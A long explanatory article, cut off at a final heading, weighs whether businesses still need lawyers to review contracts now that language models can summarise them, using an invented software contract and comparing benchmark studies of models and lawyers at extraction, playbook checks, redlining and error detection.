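# Do businesses still need lawyers to read contracts now that language models can summarise them?

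## What does a business buy when it pays a lawyer to read a contract?

A commercial contract sets out what one business will deliver, what the other will pay, how long the arrangement lasts and who bears the loss if it goes wrong. Many run to dozens of pages. Businesses have long paid lawyers to read contracts before signing them. These lawyers are either in-house counsel, whom the business employs, or outside counsel, who work in independent law firms. In this work, usually called contract review, the lawyer finds the terms that matter, explains them to the client and proposes changes.

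Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, now do part of this work in seconds. Peter Smith, a lawyer at the firm Fennemore, said in the *Idaho Business Review* in August 2026 that a client can upload a 50-page contract and get back a summary, a list of the important provisions and some suggested revisions. "So why pay a lawyer to do any of that?" he asked, and called the question legitimate. The question is hard to answer as it stands because "reading the contract" covers several services that lawyers sell together.

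### Seven services and an invented contract

An invented contract makes the services easier to tell apart. A customer agrees to pay a software supplier $200,000 a year for three years, and the supplier will store the customer's data. Two clauses deal with things going wrong:

> **Clause 9.** The Supplier's total liability under this agreement will not exceed one year's fees.
>
> **Clause 14.** The Supplier will cover in full the Customer's losses from a data breach.

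Clause 9 is a liability cap, a limit on how much one party can owe the other. Clause 14 is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's specified losses. No term in the contract determines which clause prevails. Suppose that hackers steal the data and the customer loses $1 million. The supplier owes $200,000 if clause 9 prevails and the full $1 million if clause 14 does. The $800,000 difference is more than the customer will pay for the software over the three years.

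A lawyer who reads this contract for the customer might do any of the following.

| Service | What the customer wants to know | Can a summary supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the terms | Is there a liability cap, and where? | Yes |
| Explaining them | What does an indemnity do? | Yes |
| Interpreting unclear ones | Does clause 9 limit clause 14? | It can flag the conflict but not settle it |
| Assessing risk | How likely is a breach, and what would it cost us? | Only in general terms |
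| Applying the contract to the client's situation | Our own employee leaked the data. Does clause 14 still help us? | No |
| Negotiating changes | Will the supplier accept an exception to the cap? | No |
| Standing behind the answer | Who answers for it if the advice is wrong? | No |

Finding and explaining need only the document and a general knowledge of how such clauses work. Much of the finding is extraction, which means copying out stated facts or clauses, such as a renewal date or the cap itself. For interpretation, a good summary would set the two clauses side by side and warn that they conflict, but it can't faithfully settle a question that the contract leaves open. Competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about this one. The answers further down the table depend on facts outside the contract, such as whose data the customer holds, how the leak happened and how badly the supplier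 wants the sale.

But a language model can do more than summarise a contract. Given the customer's facts, it can offer an interpretation, estimate the risk or draft a redline, which is a marked-up contract showing the changes one side proposes. Whether anyone should act on that output is a separate question from whether a summary would include it.

People who argue about what a business is paying for tend to say "judgement", which covers two skills. According to Thomson Reuters, Olga Mack, chief executive of TermScout, distinguishes legal judgement, which is reasoning well about the law, from business judgement, which is turning that reasoning into something a business can understand and act on. Legal judgement might give the customer a view on which clause a court would enforce, while business judgement might lead to advice to ask for one extra sentence and leave the rest of the contract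 alone.

### Three kinds of client

A small company with no lawyer often buys none of these services. Rocket Lawyer's *1 in 4 Business Owners Sign Contracts As-Is* reports that nearly one in four business owners in a survey of 1,102 US adults sign contracts exactly as presented. The research firm Researchscape ran the survey in spring 2026, and Rocket Lawyer, an online legal-services company that sells contract help, paid for it. Some of these owners will have read the terms and accepted them before signing. *Is it true that no one reads contracts?* (2025), from the newsletter Honest Contracts, cites a survey in which 62% of 274 US small-business owners admitted to signing contracts without reading them. Respondents' top reason was that contracts are too long and too hard to understand.

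The Legal Services Board's *New research reveals the legal struggles facing small businesses* draws on a survey of more than 10,000 firms in England and Wales. The survey covered legal problems of every sort, including late payment and tax. Only a quarter of firms used professional help with their legal issues, while around half handled them entirely alone or did nothing. Just 10% thought lawyers were cost-effective. For firms that go without professional help, the realistic alternative to a model's summary is often no reading at all. Even a mediocre summary may improve on that, unless it gives the owner the confidence to sign something they would otherwise have sought advice about.

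A company whose in-house team reviews many similar contracts usually has a playbook, a written list of the terms it accepts, rejects or offers as a fallback. If the playbook rules out any cap on data-breach losses, the reviewer's job is to notice clause 9 and send back the standard redline. Senior lawyers exercised their judgement when they wrote the playbook, so the reviewer mostly has to find terms and compare them with it. In The Law Society's *How solicitors are using AI tools for contract review*, Iain Murdoch, head of legal AI at the law firm Mills & Reeve, describes tools that extract key terms from hundreds or thousands of documents and flag the contracts with a less common term or a different jurisdiction.

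A large company on a major deal may want every service in the table and hire outside counsel to provide them. Even then, Murdoch explains, lawyers might have reviewed only a sample, say 10% of the leases or commercial agreements, to keep a significant transaction within the client's budget. With software to assist them, they can potentially review them all at a similar price. If a large company bought the customer in the invented contract, the software agreement would be one of hundreds, and with a one-in-ten sample, probably nobody on the buyer's side would open it.

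### Why clients struggle to judge the advice

Economists call services like these credence goods, a term that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) trace to work by Darby and Karni in 1973. The seller of a credence good knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often cannot verify, even afterwards, what kind or quality of service it received. The software customer may never find out whether its lawyer was right that clause 14 would prevail, because good and bad advice look the same if three years pass without a breach.

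*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a standard experimental version of the problem, which illustrates how much the uncertainty can cost. A consumer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the expert knows which. A thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. A solution is worth 10 to the consumer, and walking away is worth 1.6. If nothing binds them, purely selfish experts always supply the cheap treatment and charge their higher price for it. Consumers foresee this and expect a solution only half the time, so a visit is worth 5 minus the price, and the most they will pay (prices are whole numbers) is 3. Cheap treatment for everyone yields an average gain of 3 for consumer and expert to share, compared with 6 under honest treatment.

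The experts in this game can cheat in three ways, each with a counterpart in contract review. A lawyer can skim a contract that needs careful reading, spend too many hours on a routine one, or bill for careful reading that nobody did. Erlei's human experts behaved better than the theory predicts. These markets became more efficient under a liability rule, which required the expert to solve the problem, but not when consumers could see which treatment they got.

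A client who replaces the lawyer with a model still relies on an expert whose work they cannot evaluate. In most versions of the game without liability, people were less willing to approach an AI expert than a human one. Nobody in the experiments read a contract, so the results are evidence about trust and incentives, not about how well models read.

Some of the seven services are easier to check than others. The customer can confirm a liability cap by turning to clause 9, but to confirm that a summary has missed nothing it must read the whole contract, which is the work it hoped to avoid. Clients also differ in how much they can check. Gilson and Mnookin (1995) argued in *Business Lawyers and Value Creation for Clients* that the gap in knowledge between lawyers and clients had already narrowed dramatically as clients grew more professional. A company with its own legal department can second-guess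 outside counsel, but the owner who signs without reading has no in-house lawyer to ask.

### What the lawyer adds to the deal

If clients cannot easily judge a lawyer's advice, it is unclear why they keep paying for it. In *Value Creation by Business Lawyers*, Ronald Gilson (1984) proposed that a lawyer creates value only if taking part makes the deal worth more to the two sides jointly, after legal fees. A lawyer who only wins the client a bigger share fails this test, because the other side will hire a lawyer too, and together they will have paid two fees to divide the same sum.

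Gilson began with a theory from finance, capital asset pricing, in which markets price every asset correctly. The theory assumes that all investors have the same time horizon and the same expectations, that transacting costs nothing, and that information is free. A business lawyer would have nothing to do in such a world. None of the four assumptions holds in real deals, and Gilson hypothesised that lawyers, whom he called "transaction cost engineers", create value by designing terms that make up for these failures.

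Gilson examined indemnities, among other terms, and clause 14 shows how one can work. The supplier knows much more about its own security than the customer does, and an audit would be expensive. A promise to cover breach losses in full lets the customer do without the audit, because a supplier with poor security would hesitate to make it. But the customer can rely on the promise in this way only if clause 9 does not weaken it. A lawyer who gets a sentence added before signing to settle which clause prevails may spare both companies a costly dispute, and so pass Gilson's test. The choice of which clause prevails largely affects how the companies divide the deal's value.

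Gilson took the fact that businesses widely and voluntarily use lawyers as a sign that lawyers save them money. That inference is weaker for a credence good, because clients may keep buying a service they cannot assess. Researchers also disagree about how lawyers add value. A survey-based paper by Steven Schwarcz, discussed in *Do Transactional Lawyers Add Value?* (2007) on the blog Organizations and Markets, found that deal lawyers do so mainly by reducing regulatory costs. If so, much of what a large client pays for on a major deal is not in the contract text that a model would summarise.

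Lawyers had lost work to cheaper providers long before language models. Gilson noted in 1984 that title insurance companies were taking over searches of property records, accountants did much of the routine tax work, and consultants were increasingly designing pension plans. He suspected that lawyers "may well have created the very techniques which make them unnecessary", because once they had solved the legal problem, others could apply the solution for less. Extracting information from a contract and checking the contract against a playbook look like natural additions to his list.

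Spotting problems in a contract is not always worth much. Gilson and Mnookin blamed lawyers' reputation as deal killers on training that taught them to find problems but not to solve them. A language model costs less than a lawyer, but it has the same fault if it returns twenty warnings about an ordinary software contract.

### Three answers in dispute

Smith thinks models replace the reading and leave the judgement to lawyers. In his example, a liability cap, AI can identify the clause and explain what it generally does, while the lawyer's job is to judge whether it is enforceable, whether an exception applies and whether the client should accept the risk. The answers may depend on which state's law governs, a recent decision, or a detail the client thought too minor to stress. A contract may contain ten imperfect provisions, of which two matter. In his experience, clients really ask "Is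 this provision worth fighting over?" or "What happens if I am wrong?" Smith welcomes the loss of lawyers' near-monopoly on legal information and urges clients to use both AI and lawyers. His view comes from practice, and he earns his living from the work he expects lawyers to keep.

Others expect models to take over much of the judgement too. In a paper for the British Academy, quoted by the news site Legal Futures in *Susskind*, the legal academic and technologist Richard Susskind wrote that "our clients don't want us. They want the outcomes we bring." He argued that clients will switch once technology delivers those outcomes better or more cheaply. He has since written that there will be little work left for traditional lawyers by 2035 if the leaders of most AI companies are right about the pace of progress. A reply in the Law Gazette pointed out that Susskind was suggesting something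 similar in 2008, and that there are now more lawyers than ever. That is a fair criticism of his timing, but software in 2008 could not read a contract.

An experiment also supports this camp. In *Contract MadLibs* (August 2026), David Hoffman describes a study in which he and Yonathan Arbel blanked out a negotiated term in real agreements and asked people and models to work out what the parties had written. The models beat the practising lawyers and were better at noticing when a deal departed from the norm. Experience misled some lawyers into choosing what such contracts usually provide. Hoffman still wants judges to weigh a model's output as evidence and make the decision themselves.

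The last answer is that a client cannot safely separate reading from judgement. Ken Adams, an authority on contract drafting, made this case in *Something Else to Not Use AI For* (2024), on the blog of the contract-review vendor LegalSifter. A summary leaves out what matters less, he argued, but in a contract "everything matters". He thought it reckless to rely on anything but the contract itself, and proposed an outline that sends the reader back to the clauses. Adams tested his point on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have long since been surpassed, but his objection applies to any summary, whether a person or a model writes it.

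Kyle Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs Make Legal Advice Lossy*, gives a lawyer's reason for thinking the same. Deciding how much detail a client needs is often among the most important decisions he makes. For instance, "authors own their work" is a fair statement of copyright law, but it is dangerous to tell a business this because the rights usually end up with employers and clients. Mitchell was complaining about clients who paste his advice into chatbots and read the summary instead, but anyone who summarises a contract also has to decide how much detail to include. Smith would have the client call a lawyer when a question needs judgement, which assumes that the client can recognise one. A summary of the software contract that mentions only that "liability is limited to one year's fees" is accurate about clause 9, but it gives the customer no reason to call a lawyer.

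## How accurately do language models read contracts, compared with lawyers?

A model must read a contract accurately to summarise it well. Researchers and software companies have tested how accurately models read contracts in many ways since 2018, with scores ranging from nearly perfect to barely 50%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the tasks they set.

### How a model reviews a contract

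People who use a model to review a contract give it the full text and instructions, usually in a single prompt. Early models often could not take in that much text. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) excluded any model that could not accept 16,000 tokens, the word fragments into which models divide text. With a model with a lower limit, they would have had to split each contract and repeat its definitions with every piece. A year later, in *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) could require models to accept 128,000 tokens, enough for a contract of about 300,000 characters.

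To have a model apply a playbook, Martin and colleagues told it to act as an experienced lawyer for one side, described the two companies and listed the client's rules. For each rule, the model had to copy out the relevant lines of the contract, decide whether the contract met the rule, explain the decision and list any assumptions.

Suppose the software customer in the invented contract has a playbook that forbids any cap on the supplier's liability for a data breach. A model that reads only the indemnity in clause 14 will mark this rule as met. If it also reads the cap in clause 9, it should mark the rule as not met, because the cap may apply. It can then draft a redline that adds "except for losses under clause 14" to clause 9. Without a playbook, the model can still list and summarise the terms, but it has to infer which ones matter to the customer.

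### Missed problems and false alarms

Researchers usually score this work by counting two kinds of error. Suppose a model checks ten contracts against ten playbook rules, making 100 decisions, and lawyers have established that the contracts break a rule in 20 of the 100 cases.

| | Contract breaks the rule | Contract complies |
|---|---|---|
| Model raises a warning | 16 | 8 (false alarms) |
| Model raises no warning | 4 (missed problems) | 72 |

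The model caught 16 of the 20 problems, so its recall is 80%. Of its 24 warnings, 16 were right, so its precision is 67%. The F1 score combines the two in an average that stays low if either is low. It is twice their product divided by their sum, which here gives 0.73. Accuracy, the share of all 100 decisions that were right, is higher at 88%, but it is less informative because a reviewer who approved all ten contracts unread would score 80%.

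The two errors are rarely equally serious. After a false alarm, somebody spends a few minutes checking the clause, while missing the conflict between clauses 9 and 14 could cost the customer $800,000. Some studies therefore also report an F2 score, which gives recall more weight and is 0.77 in this example.

But a model can return so many false alarms that a lawyer might as well read the contract. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, examined RoBERTa, an older and much simpler language model, set to find as much as possible. It found 82% of the passages that experts had marked in 102 contracts. It also returned about 300 passages per contract, and nearly two-thirds of them were offered as answers to questions that the contract did not address.

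A stricter measure, the all-pass score, is the share of tasks on which a model meets every requirement. If a model had to apply ten rules to each contract, and had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it would get all ten right on about 35% of contracts. The all-pass score is more useful than the average to a client with one contract to sign.

### The early contests

In 2018, contract-review software from the company LawGeex competed with 20 US lawyers at finding the issues in five confidentiality agreements. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports that the software averaged 94% accuracy and the lawyers 85%, judged against answers written by senior academic lawyers. The two best lawyers each scored 95%, while one lawyer found only 55% of the issues in one of the agreements. The software took 26 seconds and the lawyers an average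 of 92 minutes. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who helped to choose the issues, thought the lawyers did better in the contest than they would in normal work, because they had no other tasks to distract them.

Martin and colleagues, who worked for the legal software company Onit, repeated the exercise with language models in January 2024. They used ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand. Junior lawyers, reviewers from outsourcing firms that do routine legal work in bulk, and several models checked the contracts against a playbook. The researchers marked their answers against the majority view of a group of senior lawyers.

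| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 score | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 85% | 88% | 0.86 | 56 | $74.26 |
| Outsourced reviewers | 82% | 93% | 0.87 | 201 | $36.85 |
| Best GPT-4 version | 91% | 84% | 0.87 | 4.7 | $0.25 |

The model missed fewer issues than the people did but raised more false alarms. At identifying the wording responsible for an issue, it scored 0.69, below the outsourced reviewers (0.77) and slightly above the junior lawyers (0.67). The paper's headline cost saving of 99.97% is for a cheaper model, but the model in the table still saves 99.7% compared with a junior lawyer.

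The researchers also spent an average of 16 hours setting up and testing the instructions, about as long as it takes to brief people for the same work. A company that signs hundreds of similar contracts soon recovers that time, but one that signs three a year may not.

### Finding terms and facts

Later studies tested extraction separately. Liu and colleagues, university researchers, gave 19 models 102 real contracts and asked each model to find 41 categories of clause. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training, supervised by experienced lawyers, had marked the correct passages. In about 70% of the searches, the contract had no clause of the requested type. When it did have one, the model had to return the whole marked passage to get credit.

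GPT-4.1 and its smaller version had the highest F1 scores, at 0.64 each, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.50. But when the contract did contain the clause, Gemini wrongly reported that there was none 1% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-4.1. Gemini's F2 score was well above its F1 score, which happens only when recall is higher than precision, so its low F1 score was mostly due to false alarms. A client who mainly fears missing a clause could sensibly choose Gemini despite its lower F1 score. Some of the small models that a company can run on its own computers did far worse, and one wrongly reported "no related clause" 31% of the time.

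Liu and colleagues concluded that most of the 19 models they tested perform at about the level of junior legal assistants. They did not test any people, so the comparison rests on their impression of what juniors can do. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Newer models did better in a study from May 2026. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked six models for 26 facts and clauses from each of 24 public contracts. At least two lawyers had annotated every contract, and a senior lawyer had settled their disagreements. Lincoln and colleagues also work for Onit, whose specialist model came first with an F1 score of 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 followed at 0.82, with GPT-5.4 at 0.78. With so few contracts and a single run per model, those gaps are too small to rank the leaders. Scores differed much more from one fact to another than between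 these models.

| What the models had to find | Lowest F1 score of the six | Highest F1 score of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the parties | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Governing law | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Indemnity | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Limits on liability | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Annual contract value | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Every contract names its parties, but the reader may have to calculate its annual value from monthly fees or a payment schedule. Lincoln and colleagues also scored the answers strictly. They did not convert sums of money to a common format, so a model could lose marks for writing a correct figure differently. They suspected that such rules explain much of the remaining error. Even so, a business that wants to know what it spends under 500 contracts should check the models' figures.

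The general-purpose models cost 15 to 46 cents per contract and took one and a half to six minutes. Onit's model cost under 2 cents per contract when it processed all 24 together. At these prices, extraction costs little even for thousands of contracts.

Some companies will not send confidential contracts to an outside provider, but they can run open models themselves. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested ten such models on whether a contract supports a given statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The best model was right 81% of the time without any training on the task, about 6% below an older, simpler system trained for it.

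### Checking rules and proposing changes

Vals AI, which tests AI products, compared four legal assistants with a group of lawyers in February 2025. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) calls it the first systematic attempt to test such tools independently. The product from Harvey, a legal AI company, scored 94.8% on questions about documents, compared with 70.1% for the lawyers. Harvey's product matched or beat the lawyers on five of its six tasks, the exception being redlining, according to Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025). None of the other products beat the lawyers at redlining either, as Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports. The published results may make the industry's products look better than they are, because vendors chose which tasks to enter and LexisNexis withdrew from all but one task after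 Vals AI had written the report.

Checking a contract against a playbook is harder than answering a question about it, because the model must also compare what it finds with a standard. Melli (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Takes a Step Forward*, tested this on 494 decisions with answers set by people. GPT-5.4 was right 80% of the time and the newer GPT-5.5 77%, mainly because GPT-5.5 raised a third more false alarms. Both models missed more than a fifth of the cases in which a contract broke the rule. They did better when told exactly what to change. Of 200 requested revisions, GPT-5.5 made 87.5% acceptably and GPT-5.4 made 85%. Melli works for LegalOn, which sells contract-review software. The test used rules that depend on precise wording, so the models would probably do better on a typical playbook.

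LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) describes typical errors that general models make. A model may find a clause on rent increases but not compare the figure with the client's limit. It may also pass a contract that meets only one part of a two-part rule, or fail to notice that a required statement is missing. LegalOn blames these errors on how people usually use the models, which is to give them the contract and all the rules at once. LegalOn's own product runs on the same general models but makes about 21 separate checks on each contract.

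LegalOn compared its product with ten other systems in 3,282 paired reviews. An AI judge that wasn't told which system wrote each review preferred LegalOn's in 61% to 79% of comparisons on five clauses that the company describes in detail. LegalOn's reviews took 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 40.4 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. These preferences don't measure error rates, because the better of two reviews may still be wrong. LegalOn also compared its separate checks with a rival's single pass, so any client may be able to get some of the same advantage by asking one question at a time.

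Legal software tends to come first in tests run by the company that sells it. Onit's model came first in Onit's study, and LegalOn's product came first in LegalOn's. GC AI's *In-House Legal Bench* ranks GC AI above ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in every category. These results could all be honest, since a company naturally tests the work it built its product to do. They are better evidence of what specialist software can do than of how badly the alternatives perform.

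An April 2026 study by Ivo, another seller, compared three reviewers on 19 real contracts: a senior lawyer from one of the top 25 US firms, Ivo's product, and Claude for Word, which used Opus 4.6. Ivo's product had the client's playbook in its settings, while Claude received it in the prompt. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* reports that three technology lawyers scored the anonymised redlines out of ten for issue spotting, precise editing, formatting, judgement and comments. The lawyer averaged 4.56, Ivo 4.52 and Claude 3.50.

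One lawyer and 19 contracts are far too few to draw any conclusion from a gap of 0.04. Another lawyer from the same firm might have scored a point higher or lower. Claude's deficit is more likely to be real, and Ivo reports that it was largest in precise editing and judgement. The most surprising result is that a senior practitioner at a leading firm, doing ordinary commercial work, got less than half marks from other practitioners.

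Ivo's speed figures also need careful reading. The lawyer took ten hours for all 19 contracts, or about half an hour each, while Ivo's figure of 2 minutes and 45 seconds is an average for one contract. That makes the software roughly eleven times faster. Comparing the lawyer's total with Ivo's average would wrongly suggest that it was about two hundred times faster.

The most recent large test is the Ivo-micro1 ContractBench, which Ivo built with the AI company micro1. It has 350 review tasks on five types of agreement. Experts wrote the tasks, and lawyers' criteria, weighted by importance, determine the score. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best model had scored 58% as of October 20, 2026. All three authors work for micro1, and Yang led the development of its legal benchmarks.

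The seven models in the breakdown averaged 64% on commercial leases and about 50% on research partnerships. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on leases, with 69%. GPT-6 Astra came last on four of the five types of agreement and scored only 37% on research partnerships. Developers have released newer models since October, and some will probably score higher. GPT-5.5's false alarms are a reason to test a new model before switching to it.

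### Why extraction scores are higher

Onit's 0.84 and ContractBench's 58% can't be compared directly because they measure different tasks. In an extraction test, the question specifies what the model should look for, whereas in a full review the reviewer has to notice what is wrong, decide whether it matters and write better wording.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small open model for Japanese law that scored much higher at drafting contracts than at reviewing clauses. Given a list of agreed terms, the model wrote whole contracts that scored 0.83 for including those terms consistently. It scored 0.24 when given one clause and asked for the client's risks, points to negotiate and a better version. The list supplied everything the contract needed, whereas the review required the model to identify the points itself. The drafting score comes from only six contracts, and the review score counts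 how many points from an official commentary the model reproduced, so it gives no credit for good points that the commentary lacked.

Lawyers agree less about the ideal redline than about the names of the parties, which complicates every test of full review. In *Better Call GPT*, the senior lawyers who set the answer key disagreed even on yes-or-no playbook decisions. They scored 0.72 for consistency with one another, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, while the junior lawyers scored 0.77 and the outsourced reviewers 1. When a model departs from the senior lawyers' majority view, it may therefore be wrong, or its answer may match that of a competent minority.

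Zhang and colleagues' breakdown contains no lawyer's score on ContractBench, so a model that scores 58% is not necessarily 42 points behind a lawyer. The 4.56 in Ivo's earlier study suggests that a lawyer would lose plenty of marks too. Scores for full review help to compare models and track progress, but they are little help in deciding whether to replace a lawyer unless lawyers have done the same tasks.

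Scores also depend on the scoring rule. ContractBench gives partial credit, so a redline that fixes five small problems but misses a serious one can still score fairly well, even though important criteria carry extra weight. Scores are much lower when a system must meet every criterion to pass a task. Zhang and colleagues cite a Harvey test of longer legal assignments. In one evaluation on that test, the best general model met about 83% of the individual criteria, but in another, the leading system met every criterion on only about a quarter of the tasks.

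### What this supports for routine contracts

A company with a playbook and a steady flow of similar contracts has good reason to let a model do the first reading. In *Better Call GPT*, a model that is now obsolete matched the people who usually do this work on ten procurement contracts. Later models find standard terms with few errors and cost less than a dollar per contract. Direct comparisons with lawyers are few and small, and sellers ran most of them, but none suggests that junior lawyers are clearly better at routine checks.

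The remaining cost is mostly for checking the model's work. At the rates in *Better Call GPT*, 15 minutes of a junior lawyer's time costs about $20, or 80 times as much as the model's whole review. Warnings are quick to check if the model quotes the clause that prompted them. Looking for problems the model missed costs more, because someone has to read the contract again. A company can estimate how many problems the model will miss by running it on old contracts that its lawyers have already reviewed. It can then decide whether the miss rate is tolerable for a $5,000 order, and whether it is tolerable for a contract the business depends on.

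A small company without a lawyer is in a weaker position, though it may have more to gain. It usually has no playbook, so it tends to ask the open question, "Is there anything wrong with this contract?", which is closer to the full review on which models score worst. A more specific question, such as "Does anything limit what the supplier pays us after a data breach?", should help because it directs the model to clauses 9 and 14, unlike a request for a summary. But the owner has to know enough about contracts to ask it.

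## What can a contract summary leave out?

An owner who doesn't know what to ask has to rely on whatever a summary happens to include. Suppose a model gives the software customer this summary:

> The agreement runs for three years at $200,000 a year. The Supplier will store the Customer's data. The Supplier's total liability will not exceed one year's fees.

Every sentence in the summary matches the contract, but it omits clause 14, the supplier's promise to cover data-breach losses in full. If hackers cause a $1 million loss, a customer who relies on this summary will probably claim only $200,000. If the summary instead included clause 14 but omitted clause 9, the customer might go without insurance because it expects the supplier to pay for everything. Checking each sentence of either summary against the contract would not reveal the omission.

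Some training material for language models counts a summary as correct even when it leaves out part of a clause. *LegalDrill* (2026), which describes a way to train small models in legal reasoning, gives an example. A short description of a clause mentioned a restriction on precise location data but left out other location data that the clause allowed the company to collect. The small model called the description inaccurate because of the omission, and a larger model marked that answer wrong. The mark is right if the question is whether the description follows from the clause, but somebody who wanted to know what the company could collect would also consider the description inaccurate.

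### Exceptions, definitions and missing terms

A summary can mislead even if it includes clause 14. Each row below shows one detail added to the invented contract but left out of the summary.

| Summary | What the summary omits | Consequence for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| "The Supplier covers data-breach losses in full." | An exception for breaches that the customer's own staff cause | No cover if an employee leaks the data |
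| "The Supplier covers data-breach losses in full." | A definition of "data breach" as an intrusion into the supplier's own servers | No cover if hackers attack the company that hosts the data for the supplier |
| "The Supplier covers data-breach losses in full." | A cross-reference, "subject to clause 9" | Cover stops at $200,000 |
| "The Supplier will store the Customer's data." | The fact that no term requires the supplier to return the data | The customer may have to bargain for its own data when the contract ends |

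A summary can easily miss a definition, because definitions often sit many pages from the clauses they affect and a defined term can look like an ordinary word. People who write tests for models make this mistake too. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tests models with and without a contract's own definitions, describes an answer key that wrongly listed user guides and technical manuals among the rights a contract did not grant. The contract explicitly granted rights to "Documentation", which covered both.

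A missing term is harder to notice because there is no sentence to summarise, and it can be expensive. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites the US case *Perini v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*. The contract had no waiver of consequential damages, a term by which the parties give up claims for knock-on losses such as lost profits. This led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract fee.

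A reader needs to know what such contracts usually contain to notice that a term is missing. Models can supply some of this knowledge. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that they reconstructed a hidden clause with 61% accuracy when given the rest of the contract. Liu and colleagues found that models can also identify whether a particular clause is present, though with some misses. A request for a summary doesn't cover missing terms, so a client who wants to know about them needs to ask separately.

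Rewritten summaries are prone to invented content, according to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025). Some clients may prefer a summary made up of quotations from the contract, which reduces this risk. But a summary made up of accurate quotations can omit an important clause just as easily as a rewritten one.

### Drafting errors

Contracts also contain mistakes, and a summary can hide them. If clause 14 referred to "clause 19" when the drafter meant clause 9, a summariser might write what the drafter meant without mentioning the error. The client would then sign the contract without knowing the error was there.

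Lawyers look for such errors in a final check before signing, called scrubbing. Bang, Fielding and colleagues built *ContractScrub* (ICML 2026) to test whether models can do it. Nine lawyers, each with at least eight years in practice, recorded the defects they found in 44 commercial contracts and added more. Half of the test's 3,014 items require the model only to find the contract's defined terms. The rest cover eight kinds of error, including 689 capitalised terms that the contract never defines and 130 references to the wrong party. The test requires no outside law, because each contract sets its own conventions.

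The main score is recall, averaged over the nine categories so that a rare type of error counts as much as a common one. Only one model scored above 60% in the original study. Chen, Parker and colleagues later ran the test and a set of legal summarising tasks on other models (*Thomson*, 2026).

| Model | Score for legal summaries | Recall on ContractScrub |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 62% |
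| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 51% |

The summaries were of bills, court complaints and rulings, so the two columns can't be compared point for point. But they suggest that a model can write good legal summaries and still miss a third or more of what a careful lawyer would find in a final check. The AI judge scored the summaries for completeness by comparing them with reference answers, so a model would lose little for omitting something that the reference also omitted. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, built ContractScrub and a competing model. Models newer than these three are now available and may well do better.

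Most of these errors are harmless. A missing capital letter rarely costs anyone money, so a client might reasonably not care whether a model finds it. But a reference to the wrong party in an indemnity could reverse who pays.

### Contradictions

Clauses 9 and 14 are each clear when read alone, so a reader has to connect them to see the problem. Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested this skill on a large scale by using a model to plant almost 24,000 flaws in more than 7,500 copies of real contracts. The flaws were ambiguities, omissions, inconsistent terminology, structural errors and direct inconsistencies. About half created a conflict within the contract and half a conflict with the law.

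The four models tested were small or are now old, so their scores mainly show how this task can go wrong. In one of the two collections of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered contracts, but only about 49% of its warnings were right. The published figures imply that it also flagged roughly 95% of the unaltered contracts, so it would have done about as well by answering "yes" every time. Some of its warnings about unaltered contracts may have been justified, since the lawyers who built ContractScrub found existing defects in contracts from the same collection.

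Some models found omissions particularly difficult to detect. In the other collection, Llama 3.3 detected only about 15% of the contracts from which the researchers had removed something the law required. When the models explained the flaws they found, AI judges rated the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but only about 2 for completeness. A client would have found the explanations easy to read and seen little sign that anything was missing.

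The distance between two conflicting clauses also matters. In *CONTRAVIS*, Sante, Lima and colleagues (2026) planted five contradictions in each of four contracts and compared two ways of using the same model. In the first, the model received only the contract text. In the second, software linked each paragraph to any paragraph it cited and to the five most similar in meaning, and the model read the linked paragraphs together.

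| Length of contract | Found by the model alone | Found with linked paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pages | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 31 pages | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 47 pages | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 55 pages | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

With the links, the number of planted contradictions found rose from 8 to 15 out of 20, but false alarms also rose, from 6 to 13. Four contracts are too few to give a reliable error rate, and newer models may handle long documents better. Still, a client could try a similar method without special software by asking the model to quote every clause that affects what the supplier pays and then consider those clauses together.

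Programs that check a contract's logic are another option. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) describes ContractCheck, which runs predefined consistency checks on agreements to buy a company's shares. The researchers planted five inconsistencies in a 21-page agreement, and the program could detect all of them. One was a clause about the company's real estate, although the contract also stated that the company owned none. The researchers chose both the errors and the checks, so the test demonstrates the method but doesn't show how many errors it would miss in someone else's contract.

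Three contract lawyers who tried Sante and colleagues' software could label each warning as a real contradiction, a false one or an exception. The exception label matters for the software customer because clause 14 may be an exception to the cap that the drafter forgot to mention in clause 9. The supplier would then owe the full $1 million. Courts have rules for resolving such conflicts, but a client can use them only if it knows about the conflict.

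### When a summary settles an open question

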